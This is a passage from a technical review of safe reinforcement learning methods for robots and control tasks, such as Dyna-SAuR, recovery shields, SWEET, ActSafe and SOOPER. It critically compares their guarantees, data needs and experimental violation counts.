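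Eisele and colleagues define the viability kernel as the set of states from which some policy can avoid failure, with high probability, for a given number of steps. States outside it are irrecoverable. Dyna-SAuR uses a stricter version, in which the policy must also stay where the model is certain. An action that leads to states the model is unsure of therefore counts as a failure, even if it is actually harmless.

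In each state, the filter draws a flat dividing plane through the space of possible actions. It permits the actions on one side and moves any other action to the nearest permitted one. A plane is the right shape if the next state depends linearly on the action, which is often roughly true over a short time step. The filter network outputs a vector u with a length between 0 and 1, and an action a is permitted if

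w · a ≥ (2|u| − 1) × ‖w‖₁

Here w is u scaled to length 1, and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its components. As u gets longer, the filter goes from permitting almost everything to permitting almost nothing.

For a cart that balances a pole, the action is a single force between −1 (full left) and 1 (full right). If the network outputs 0.75, the filter permits only forces of at least 0.5, so it raises a proposed force of 0.2 to 0.5. An output of −0.75 permits only forces of −0.5 or below. An output of 0.1 forbids only forces below −0.8.

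The permitted side always includes at least one of the most extreme actions, so the filter can't forbid full force in both directions and permit only gentle pushes, even when the agent has tried only gentle pushes. The model must therefore be accurate for some extreme actions before the filter can permit anything safely, which greatly increases the amount of data it needs.

### A discount factor that sets the horizon

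The researchers train the filter with reinforcement learning in simulated rollouts. It receives a reward of 1 for every step on which the agent stays safe and the model's uncertainty stays low. If either condition fails, the filter receives −1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, and the rollout ends. The researchers set γ to 0.99, so this penalty is −100.

Discounting by γ has the same effect on average as ending each rollout with probability 1 − γ at every step. With γ = 0.99, the expected rollout length is 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps, a much longer safety horizon than SPICE's five. Failures after step 100 still count, but they get less weight the later they occur.

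If the agent certainly leaves the permitted region after T more steps, the filter's total discounted reward is

(1 − 2γ^T) / (1 − γ)

| Steps before leaving | Value |
|---|---|
| 0 | −100 |
| 10 | −81 |
| 69 | 0 |
| 100 | 27 |
| 500 | 99 |

Eisele and colleagues interpret the value as an expected time to failure, which is exact only when the time of failure is certain. For example, a state in which the agent has a 50% chance of failing immediately and otherwise never fails has a value of 0, as does a state from which it is sure to fail in 69 steps. The value is a useful training signal, but designers can't use it to determine how likely a failure is.

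A filter that learned only from these rewards could become too strict, since forbidding more actions rarely lowers its reward. Training therefore subtracts a small penalty proportional to the length of u. Rollouts also start disproportionately often from states shortly before a simulated failure and from states on routes that earn the agent a high reward. The first kind lets the filter practise where it has gone wrong, and the second discourages it from blocking useful behaviour. When the researchers removed the penalty on CartPole, the filter was still safe but the agent earned less reward. Without the special starting states, failures increased.

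### Between a shield and a safety critic

Like a shield, Dyna-SAuR needs a description of the unsafe states, learns the dynamics from ordinary transitions, and corrects each action before the agent takes it. But it does all its simulation beforehand, and a small network stores the result, as a safety critic does. When the agent has to act, Dyna-SAuR runs only this network and moves the action to the permitted side of a plane, whereas SPICE solves a quadratic program over the next five steps and AMBS simulates 512 futures.

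The Dyna-SAuR filter can learn from any number of simulated falls without damaging the robot, so it avoids the main drawback of safety critics, which need real violations to learn from. However, it adds a second source of error, because the filter network may have learned the wrong plane in some state even if the model is perfect. Training ends when the length of simulated test runs stops improving, and no theorem limits the chance of failure after that. Dyna-SAuR's guarantees are therefore those of an end-to-end neural method, although its data requirement is closer to a shield's.

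### Four million steps before the filter

In each round, Dyna-SAuR fits the ensemble to all the real data so far, trains a new filter in the model, and then trains a new control policy, which takes 40,000 filtered steps in the real environment. Those steps join the data for the next round.

Eisele and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks with ten runs each. In CartPole, a cart has to drive to a goal at 4.1, near the track limit at 4.8, without dropping the pole or leaving the track. In Walker, a two-legged robot has to walk as fast as possible while keeping its torso within a range of heights and angles. If the robot jumps too hard, it can't prevent a violation once it is in the air, so the filter has to intervene before take-off.

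| | CartPole | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers that describe a state | 4 | 17 |
| Numbers that describe an action | 1 | 6 |
| Real steps before the first filter | 30,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Source of those steps | balancing controller | partly trained walking agent |
| Filtered real steps per round | 40,000 | 40,000 |

In both tasks, the researchers added noise to the controller's actions and replaced every second action with a random one, so that the data covered the whole range of actions. If each force has ten levels, the cart has 10 possible actions, but a robot with six joints has a million. Eisele and colleagues attribute the four million steps to the filter's need for an accurate model on one whole side of a plane in six dimensions.

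Nothing protected the agent while it collected these data, and the paper doesn't report how often it failed. A half-trained walker that takes a random action at every second step probably fell often. Episodes last at most 500 steps, so four million steps make at least 8,000 episodes, and even one fall per hundred episodes would mean at least 80 falls. The four million steps also don't include the training the walking agent needed to learn to walk.

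Almost all the real interaction on Walker probably came before the filter existed. The reported computing times were around 7 hours to train one filter and around 24 hours for a complete run, so a run had time for only about three rounds of filtered steps. It would take 100 rounds to equal the initial data. On CartPole, the same calculation gives at most twelve rounds, or 480,000 filtered steps.

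Once the filter was in place, it worked well. On CartPole the agent failed at most once per run. On both tasks it had at least 100 times fewer failures than each of three other methods:

- PPO-Lagrangian, a standard algorithm with an adjustable penalty for violations and no dynamics model
- DH-RL, an earlier method that learns the same kind of dividing plane by interacting with a simulator
- Infoprop-Dyna, which learns the same kind of dynamics model but ignores safety

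The paper plots each method's failures on a logarithmic chart and states only the ratio in the text. Dyna-SAuR got more reward than the other two safe methods on CartPole and about as much as PPO-Lagrangian on Walker. Infoprop-Dyna got the most reward on both tasks.

All the failure counts begin after the initial data is collected. PPO-Lagrangian and DH-RL trained for an equal number of steps before their failures were counted, so the comparison is fair to them. But like the ADVICE charts, the comparison measures the finished safety mechanism and leaves out any failures during the data collection needed to build it. Eisele and colleagues argue that existing logs could replace the initial data. That would help an operator who has similar logs, but the initial data was collected by taking random actions half the time, which few operators allow.

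The experiments also don't show how much of the hundredfold reduction comes from avoiding uncertain regions, which is the method's central idea. The researchers removed the special starting states, the penalty on strictness and the new description of the plane, one at a time. With DH-RL's original description of the plane, the method couldn't learn a reliable filter. But they didn't train a filter that ignores uncertainty, and none of the competing methods used a learned model for safety, so the reduction is evidence only for the method as a whole.

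### A backup policy triggered by uncertainty

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli's shield uses a separate Gaussian process to predict how each number in the state will change in the next step. A Gaussian process gives a bell curve of likely outputs for each input. It assumes that similar inputs have similar outputs, so the curve is narrow near recorded data and widens further away.

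Like RECREG, the shield forecasts what would happen if the agent took the proposed action and then followed the backup policy. Here the forecast covers N steps of the backup policy. At each step, the forecast is an ellipsoid around the expected state, and the ellipsoid is larger when there is more noise or less data. The shield permits the action if every ellipsoid lies inside the safe region and the last one lies inside a home region, where the backup policy can keep the agent safe indefinitely. Otherwise the backup policy takes over immediately. It should still be able to bring the agent to the home region, because the shield checked this one step earlier.

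Greater uncertainty therefore triggers the backup sooner. Suppose a car expects to stop 2 metres from a wall. If the ellipsoid extends 1 metre either side of that point, the shield permits the action. If the model was trained on little data about braking at this speed and the ellipsoid extends 3 metres, past the wall, the shield rejects the action, although the expected stopping point is the same.

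The designers choose how much risk to allow at each step, and the risks add up over an episode. For a one-legged hopping robot, Goodall and Belardinelli allowed a risk of 1 in 10,000 per step. Over 1,000 steps this comes to 10%, so the theorem guarantees only a 90% chance that the whole episode is safe.

The ellipsoids are somewhat smaller than that theory requires. For a permitted risk of 1 in 100,000, the shield extends them to 4.26 standard deviations. That is correct for a single direction, but the proof assumes that at most 1 in 100,000 outcomes fall outside the whole ellipsoid. For the cart and pole, whose state has four numbers, about 1 in 900 do. This matters less in practice than those figures suggest, because an agent usually fails by crossing one particular boundary, and the risk of crossing any single flat boundary at a given step is still within the limit. However, a correct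 guarantee would have to add up the risks across all the boundaries and all the steps in the forecast.

The bell curves are another approximation. Goodall and Belardinelli tested whether sampled forecasts follow them. For the cart and pole, the forecasts passed at most steps, but on the obstacle tasks every forecast from about the twelfth step onwards failed. The forecasts may still be good enough for ordinary purposes, because a test with 5,000 samples detects even small deviations. But enforcing a risk limit of 1 in 100,000 depends on the far tails of the curve, where small deviations matter most.

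### What the recovery shield starts with

Goodall and Belardinelli's backup policy is a simple linear controller that pushes the system back towards a resting point. They compute the controller's home region in advance with existing software for analysing control systems. This takes some knowledge of the dynamics, and for the hopping robot they derived the controller from the simulator itself. The Gaussian processes then only have to learn what happens outside the home region, and their first data come from random experience.

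The main results are the share of safe episodes at the end of training, not the number of violations during training, so they can't be compared directly with Dyna-SAuR's count of failures. On the cart and pole, the policy reached its best performance with less than a tenth of the interaction that PPO-Lagrangian and CPO needed.

In one variant of that task, as in Dyna-SAuR's CartPole test, the cart has to move as well as balance. The shielded agent earned an average reward of 30.7 on this variant, while CPO earned 152 and was unsafe 2% of the time. Better data might not have closed this gap, because two similar shields that knew the dynamics exactly and faced no noise earned only 43.2 and 65.1. The backup policy probably limits the reward, since it can rescue the cart only from states fairly close to rest. Dyna-SAuR has no fixed backup policy, so its permitted region can move further from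 where it began.

Gaussian processes also limit how much data the method can use. Exact calculation time grows with the cube of the number of transitions, so the shield summarises them with a smaller set of points. In a timing test on the cart and pole, a 100-step forecast with 1,000 data points took 6.5 seconds, compared with 116 seconds for simulating 5,000 futures, but that is still too slow for balancing a real pole. Four million transitions, as in the Walker task, would be a serious problem.

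### When the permitted region stops growing

In both methods, new data make the model more certain, so the filter permits more actions. On CartPole, the initial data lay far from the goal. The region where the model was certain spread towards the goal over several rounds, and the agent's reward rose gradually. On Walker, the region grew much less and the reward stagnated. Eisele and colleagues say their method has limited ability to expand this region in high-dimensional spaces.

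Yang and colleagues analyse how far such growth can go for an agent that explores only a zone that is safe under every next state its model allows. Data from the zone shrink the sets of possible next states. Inside the zone, the agent observes the true next state and can rule out all the others. Outside the zone, it can rule out any next state that would break the known limit on how fast results change.

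Suppose that limit is 2, so a change of 1 in the state or action changes the result by at most 2. If the agent has observed one result, the result of an action at a distance of 1 must lie within 2 of it. At a distance of 5, it only has to lie within 10, and the original model may already be more precise than that. Observations therefore help only near the edge of the zone. If they rule out enough possibilities there, the zone grows and the agent can make new observations further out.

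The zone stops expanding at an equilibrium, when it is the largest one the model allows and more data from inside it cannot make the model more precise. Only new knowledge from outside, such as a tighter limit, can then restart the growth.

Yang and colleagues had no violations in experiments on three small simulated tasks. The zone reached 100% of its possible size for a mass that the agent pushes along a line, 96% for a unicycle avoiding an obstacle, and 52% for a pendulum. The pendulum's zone may have stopped growing early because the algorithm uses an approximation that misses some deletions, since finding the most precise model exactly would take too long.

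The results for the sliding mass show how suddenly expansion can fail:

| Assumed limit on change | Dynamics known in advance near rest | Rounds | Share of the possible zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.73 (true value) | yes | 8 | 100% |
| 1.90 | yes | 10 | 100% |
| 2.00 | yes | 2 | 1.1% |
| 2.50 | yes | 1 | 0.8% |
| 1.73 | no | 1 | 0.04% |

Overestimating the limit by 10% only slowed the expansion, but a 16% overestimate stopped it almost immediately. An engineer who sets the limit high for safety could end up with an agent that hardly moves.

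This task needs very little data. It has 6,355 state-action pairs, and one visit to each pair in the zone is enough because the environment is assumed to be deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always has the same result. It also helps that the agent can start from any state.

The dynamics in the Dyna-SAuR experiments are probably deterministic, since the usual CartPole and Walker simulators add no noise. The recovery shield's environments are not deterministic, because they include disturbances and sensor noise. If the noise is bounded, a weaker form of the argument about equilibrium still holds. The sets shrink to the width of the noise instead of to a single state, and the zone stops growing sooner. If the noise is unbounded, as Eisele and colleagues assume in their theory, no zone is safe forever, so they define their viability kernel over a finite number of steps.

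Smoothness is more doubtful for walking robots. A robot's motion changes abruptly when its foot touches the ground, so any valid limit on change would have to be very large. In the sliding-mass task, a large limit ended the expansion immediately. This may partly explain why the region grew so little on Walker, though the number of dimensions could also explain it. The recovery shield assumes smooth dynamics outright, which suits a car on a road better than the hopping robot.

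The analysis also requires the predicted set to contain the true next state from the start, which neither method can ensure. Dyna-SAuR relies on its networks to disagree wherever they are wrong, and the recovery shield's early violations show that its first estimates were too confident.

Finally, Yang and colleagues assume that the agent explores everything in its zone. The agents in the other two methods mostly go where they expect a reward and may have no reason to visit the edge of their permitted regions, so those regions can stop growing long before an equilibrium. Dyna-SAuR's filter makes this worse by steering the agent away from uncertain actions, much as a cautious shield in a finite model blocks the data that would correct it. Because Dyna-SAuR retrains its filter from scratch every round, it also can't guarantee that an action permitted in one round will still be permitted in the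 next.

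## Starting from a policy known to be safe

The walking robot in the Dyna-SAuR experiments took four million unprotected steps before it had a filter. An agent can skip that phase if it starts with a safe policy, even one that is bad at the task. Huang, Yang and Liang (2022) argue in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL* that such an agent needs hardly more data than one that explores without safety limits.

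### Exploring before there is a goal

Sample complexity is the amount of data an algorithm needs to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability. For problems with safety limits, *Learning with Safety Constraints* (HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues, 2020) defines it as the number of samples after which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the policy earns within ε of the best safe policy's reward and exceeds no limit by more than ε. For 100 states, 4 actions, episodes of 100 steps and 95% confidence, the paper's bound on sample complexity grows by only about 20% when the number of limits rises from 1 to 100. But the definition covers only the final policy, so the agent may break every limit while it collects the samples.

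Huang and colleagues also impose a limit during learning. They study reward-free learning, in which the agent first explores without any reward and must learn the environment well enough to find a near-optimal policy for whatever reward someone specifies later. A warehouse robot, for example, might learn how its building works before anyone decides what it will deliver. This makes safe exploration hard, because the agent doesn't yet have a task that would let it ignore parts of the environment.

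Costs are scaled so that an episode's total lies between 0 and 1. If a violation costs 1 and ends the episode, the expected cost is the probability of a violation. In every exploration episode, the agent's policy must have an expected cost of at most τ. The agent starts with a baseline policy whose expected cost is at most τ − κ, where κ is a known safety margin.

The SWEET algorithm estimates transition probabilities by counting. For each policy, it also computes an upper bound U on the error in the model's estimate of the policy's cost. At first the agent may run only the baseline. Once the baseline's estimated cost plus U falls below τ − κ/2, the agent may run any policy whose estimated cost plus U is at most τ. It picks the one with the largest U because it can learn the most from that policy. Exploration ends when U is small for every permitted policy.

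The proof uses mixtures of policies to show that this also teaches the agent about policies it may not run on their own. Suppose the limit is 10%, the baseline has a violation in 5% of episodes, and another policy has one in 55%. An agent that uses the dangerous policy in one episode out of ten, and the baseline in the rest, has a risk of 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 55% = 10%. Once the model is accurate enough to confirm this, the agent can gather data on the dangerous policy without exceeding the limit. So if U is small for every permitted policy, including such mixtures, it can't be very large for any other policy.

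The paper's "zero constraint violation" therefore means that, with high probability, no policy's expected cost exceeds the limit. Accidents can still happen, and the agent in the example has a violation in one episode out of ten. The theorem doesn't cover a limit of exactly zero, because that would leave no room for a margin.

A second version of SWEET handles environments with too many states to count. In this version, the agent also takes a random action with probability κ/6 at each of two consecutive steps in an episode, which uses at most a third of the margin.

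### What the margin costs

Without a safety limit, the best known bound for reward-free exploration in a finite environment is about

H × S² × A / ε²

episodes, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions and H the length of an episode. This leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. With a limit during exploration, the bound for SWEET is about

(H × S² × A / Δ²) × (1/ε² + 1/κ²)

Here Δ is the gap between the limit τ and the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve.

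The term 1/κ² comes from the time the agent spends running only the baseline. The baseline's true cost is at most τ − κ, so its estimated cost plus U is at most τ − κ + 2U, which falls below τ − κ/2 once U is less than κ/4. Since U is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of episodes, halving κ quadruples the number of episodes needed. The term at most doubles the bound if κ is at least as large as ε, but multiplies it by about 100 if ε is 0.1 and κ is 0.01.

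The factor 1/Δ² is a more serious concern. The paper's title is accurate if Δ is treated as a constant, since the bound then depends on ε and the size of the environment as it would without a safety limit. But Δ can't be larger than τ, because costs are never negative, so with a limit of 5%, 1/Δ² is at least 400. The theorem gives only an upper bound on the data needed, so the agent may need far less, but the theorem doesn't show that a strict limit adds almost nothing to the data needed.

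In the version for large environments, the bound contains a term with κ⁴ in the denominator, so halving the margin κ multiplies that term by 16. One likely reason is that a smaller margin also makes the random actions rarer.

### Why other agents still need unsafe data

The baseline policy gives the agent knowledge that other agents get from accidents, so those agents still need unsafe data. Like Yang and colleagues, Huang and colleagues accept that an agent without prior knowledge can't rule out violations.

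In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, Xiong, Du and Huang (2023) study reward-free exploration without a baseline. Their agent at first treats every action as safe. It marks states as unsafe when cost readings show that they are, then works backwards from those states as a classical shield does. The total violation is the sum of the amounts by which visited states exceed a safety threshold. Over T steps in an environment with S states, this total grows at most in proportion to √(S × T), and the researchers prove a lower bound that grows at the same rate. A run 100 times as long therefore has about a tenth of the violation per step, but the total keeps rising. The total levels off, apart from logarithmic factors, if every unsafe state exceeds the threshold by a clear amount.

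### How ActSafe extends the safe set

A bound that contains S² is useless for a robot with continuous positions and speeds. For such systems, *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) proves that an agent can stay safe in every episode and still find a near-optimal policy in finite time. The agent starts with a set of policies whose expected total cost is within a limit d. It learns the dynamics with Gaussian processes and treats every model within their confidence ranges as plausible.

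A new policy π joins the safe set if it is similar enough to a policy π′ that is already in it:

highest plausible cost of π′ + D(π, π′) ≤ d

D is an upper bound on how much the difference between the two policies' actions could change the cost. More data lowers the first term, which leaves room for a larger D. The agent therefore starts by spending a fixed number of episodes on the safe policies its model is least certain about, and ignores the reward during those episodes.

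The set can grow very slowly under this rule. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, each step has a cost of at most 1, a change in the action changes the next state by at most the same amount, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. If two policies' actions differ by only 0.001 at every step, D is at least 100, the maximum cost of an episode.

The theorem says that n episodes are enough if

n / (γ × β⁴) ≥ constant × (R + 1) × T⁶ / ε²

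Here T is the length of an episode and R is the number of times the safe set expands. The maximum information gain, γ, measures how much the model could still learn from the data, so it is larger when the dynamics are harder to learn. β sets the width of the confidence ranges and grows with γ. For very smooth dynamics, γ grows roughly like a power of the logarithm of the amount of data. For rough dynamics, it can grow so fast that no number of episodes satisfies the condition.

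Doubling the length of an episode multiplies the required number of episodes by 64, even if γ and β stay the same. Part of this increase comes from measuring ε as an error in the total reward, since longer episodes have larger totals. If ε is instead a fixed fraction of the highest possible total, the factor is 16. For 100 steps, T⁴ is still 100 million, so the bound is little help in estimating how long a real experiment would take.

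### Testing each policy in many sampled models

Finding a policy's highest cost over infinitely many plausible models is generally intractable. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead use a finite number of sampled models. Each is a complete possible version of the dynamics, drawn at random before learning starts. For example, a car might brake slightly better than expected in one model and much worse at high speed in another. The agent may run a policy only if its expected cost stays below a tightened limit in every sampled model.

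The guarantee needs just one good sample. Suppose one model lies within a small distance ζ of the real dynamics everywhere. A policy that passes in all the models also passes in that one, and the tightening covers the remaining difference. It equals

ζ × √k × T² × C / σ

where k is the number of values that describe a state, C is the highest cost per step and σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

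After each episode, the agent clips every sampled model to the range that the data still allow. If the real dynamics lie inside that range, clipping never moves the good sample farther from them. The most pessimistic models become less extreme, so policies that failed in them start to pass, and the safe set grows.

ActSafe explores in a separate phase, whereas this agent seeks reward from the start but must choose policies that take it through enough uncertainty. This requirement has no effect if the most rewarding policy already meets it. Learning ends when no safe policy meets the requirement any more.

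How many models does the guarantee require? The formula in the paper is

M ≥ log δ / log(1 − e^(−k × (B²/2 + φ)))

B limits how complicated the initial model's error can be, and e^(−φ) is the chance that a random error function stays within ζ of zero everywhere. With four state values, B = 1, a chance of 1% and δ = 0.05, M is about 2.2 billion. The 1% is optimistic, since ζ has to be tiny for long episodes. Vignola and colleagues call the number a conservative worst case. They used 30 models in their Gaussian-process experiments, which is far too few for the theorem to apply.

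The number of real episodes must be at least a constant times γ³/ε². The constant depends on the episode length T, and the proof again gives a factor of T⁶.

The assumptions of the two theorems differ mainly in what they require at the start:

| | ActSafe | Sampled models |
|---|---|---|
| Safe start | a set of policies that are safe in reality | at least one policy that is safe, with a margin, in every model the prior knowledge allows |
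| Dynamics | known limits on complexity and on the rate of change | a known initial model and a known limit on the complexity of its error |
| Noise | independent and Gaussian | independent and Gaussian |
| Smoothness | cost changes at a limited rate, policies are continuous | initial model and kernel change at a limited rate |
| Information gain | must grow slowly enough to satisfy the bound | its cube must grow more slowly than the data |

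Both methods also guarantee a near-optimal policy only among those the agent can reach through other safe policies. For example, a robot that passes an obstacle on the left can't gradually shift its route to the right without hitting it. The robot needs a safe policy in between, such as stopping in front of the obstacle.

### Ten safe episodes, or 200,000 unprotected steps

The experiments closest to the theory used Gaussian processes on two small simulated tasks, a pendulum and a pole on a cart. ActSafe explored for ten episodes and incurred no safety cost. A version that relied on the model's average prediction was unsafe, and so was OPAX, an exploration method without a safety limit. ActSafe's final reward was somewhat lower because of its caution.

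On the same two tasks, Vignola and colleagues' agent also kept every episode within the limit over five runs, and again a version that used only the average prediction did not. The agent needed recorded data to start on the cart task but not on the pendulum. On the pendulum, it found a good policy sooner than ActSafe did with three or five episodes of pure exploration. In their main experiments, they drew a new random prediction at every step instead of following complete sampled models, a shortcut that the theorem doesn't cover. There were also no violations when they drew complete models in advance, as in the theorem.

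The practical version of ActSafe drops the rule about similar policies. It permits any policy whose cost is within the limit under every currently plausible model. The paper describes these policies as a subset of the original safe set, but this isn't true in general, because they don't have to resemble any earlier safe policy. The permitted policies are still safe if the real dynamics are among the plausible models. More importantly, the initial policies are no longer permitted automatically, and if the model is too uncertain, even they can fail the cost test.

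This becomes a problem with neural networks, which start untrained. In the experiments with camera images, ActSafe therefore collected data for 200,000 steps without any penalty for unsafe behaviour. That was 4% of the 5 million training steps, but it was also 200 full episodes without protection, a phase that the theorem assumes does not occur. The ActSafe paper argues that an operator could supervise this phase. All the competing methods had the same warm-up.

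After the warm-up, ActSafe exceeded its limits much less than CPO and two methods with learned world models, and got slightly less reward than one of those two methods. The limit was an average cost of 25 per 1,000-step episode, so even an agent that always respected it could accumulate a cost of 120,000 over the remaining 4.8 million steps.

In another test, the agent trained for 300,000 steps in a "simulator" before moving to a version of the task with different motors or floor damping. After the move, it sometimes exceeded the limit unless it both allowed for model uncertainty and used an optimiser designed to respect constraints throughout training.

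One result supports the idea that safety needn't require extra data. In a task where the agent gets a reward only for swinging up a pole with the cart near the centre, ActSafe learned enough in a million exploration steps. OPAX failed with a million but succeeded with 1.25 million. As and colleagues explain that the safety limit confined the agent to a smaller area, so it found the reward sooner. This benefit depends on where the reward is, however. In this task, the limit kept the cart near the centre, where it had to be to get the reward.

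### Tests on a real race car

Vignola and colleagues also tested their method on a remote-controlled race car that receives 60 commands per second. The car had to reach a goal behind some tyres. Delays in the motors and the tracking system made this difficult, so the agent's input included recent measurements and actions, 45 numbers in all. For an input of this size, they replaced the Gaussian processes with an ensemble of five neural networks. They state that the theorems don't apply to this version.

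The networks were first trained on 25,000 real steps recorded with a policy that was safe but performed poorly. The agent then learned on the car for 75 episodes in each of three runs. The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and the limit of 15 per episode allowed light contact with the tyres. The agent improved on its starting policy and stayed within the limit throughout. A version that averaged the networks' cost estimates had the same initial training but incurred higher costs, which suggests that checking each network's estimate separately helps. However, three runs are few for estimating an expected cost, and the experiment provides no evidence about rare, severe crashes.

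Wendl and colleagues used the same kind of car to test SOOPER, which keeps the supplied policy as a backup throughout training. At each step, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic forecast of the further cost if the agent took its proposed action and then handed over to the backup policy. If the total reaches the limit, the backup policy acts instead. The agent started from a policy trained in a simulator and needed no real data before it could start. It roughly doubled its reward over five runs and stayed within the limit on the real car.

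Vignola and colleagues compared their agent with SOOPER on five simulated tasks, with 25 runs on each. Their agent stayed within the limit in every episode and earned more reward than SOOPER. An otherwise similar method that didn't allow for uncertainty exceeded the limit in some tasks.

### Where a safe policy comes from

Some industries already have a safe policy. Huang and colleagues mention rule-based driving systems and mobile phone networks run with expert guidance. A safe policy may also come from imitating experts, or from training that aims only to reduce the cost.

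Using recorded data doesn't remove the assumption of a safe starting policy, because some policy had to control the machine during recording. The 25,000 steps on the race car came from a policy that was already safe. For a second experiment, Wendl and colleagues used the simulator-trained policy to record another 25,000 steps, which they estimate to be about ten minutes of driving. Vignola and colleagues allowed the recorded policy to be unsafe in their simulated tasks, so the agent's safe start depends on data from an earlier policy that may have acted unsafely.

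A starting policy trained in a simulator may be unsafe where reality differs from the simulation. In their simulated transfer tests, Wendl and colleagues trained the starting policy under varied physical conditions and penalised it wherever these led to different predictions. The resulting policies were cautious enough to tolerate some disturbances they had never experienced. SOOPER still stayed within its limits when the researchers added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions that ranged from −1 to 1.

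A starting policy saves more data if it can already do part of the task. In one test, a robot had to reach a goal half the size of the one its starting policy had trained on. A hand-written backup policy that braked also kept the robot within the limit, but the robot learned more slowly. Agents learning the task from scratch didn't succeed within 200 episodes, even with a safe backup.

### If the supplied policy is not safe

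SWEET cannot recover from an unsafe baseline. If the baseline's true cost is above the limit, its estimated cost plus U will almost certainly stay above τ − κ/2, however much data the agent collects. The agent then never tries another policy and runs the unsafe one forever. The agent also stays on the baseline forever if the baseline is safe but its true margin is less than half of what the designers claimed, though in that case the policy it runs is safe.

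SOOPER would behave similarly. Correct forecasts would show from the start that the backup policy will exceed the limit, and SOOPER's rule would respond by switching to that same policy. The theoretical version of ActSafe also never removes a policy from its initial set. The practical version can reject an unsafe policy, but only once its model has enough data to predict the danger.

The method with sampled models depends less on a single policy and more on B, the assumed limit on the initial model's error. If B is too small, all the sampled models may have the same error, and a dangerous policy can appear safe in every one. If B is too large, there may be no policy that is safe in all of them, so the agent can't start. With four state values, raising B from 1 to 2 also multiplies the number of models needed by about 400.

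Checking a policy beforehand also takes real interaction. By the same calculation as for SPICE's model, an operator needs about 60 test episodes without a violation to confirm that the policy's violation rate is within a 5% limit, and about 120 to confirm that it is at least 2.5 percentage points below that limit. A factory that has run the same controller for years may already have this record. For a new robot, someone has to run those episodes with only the untested policy in control.
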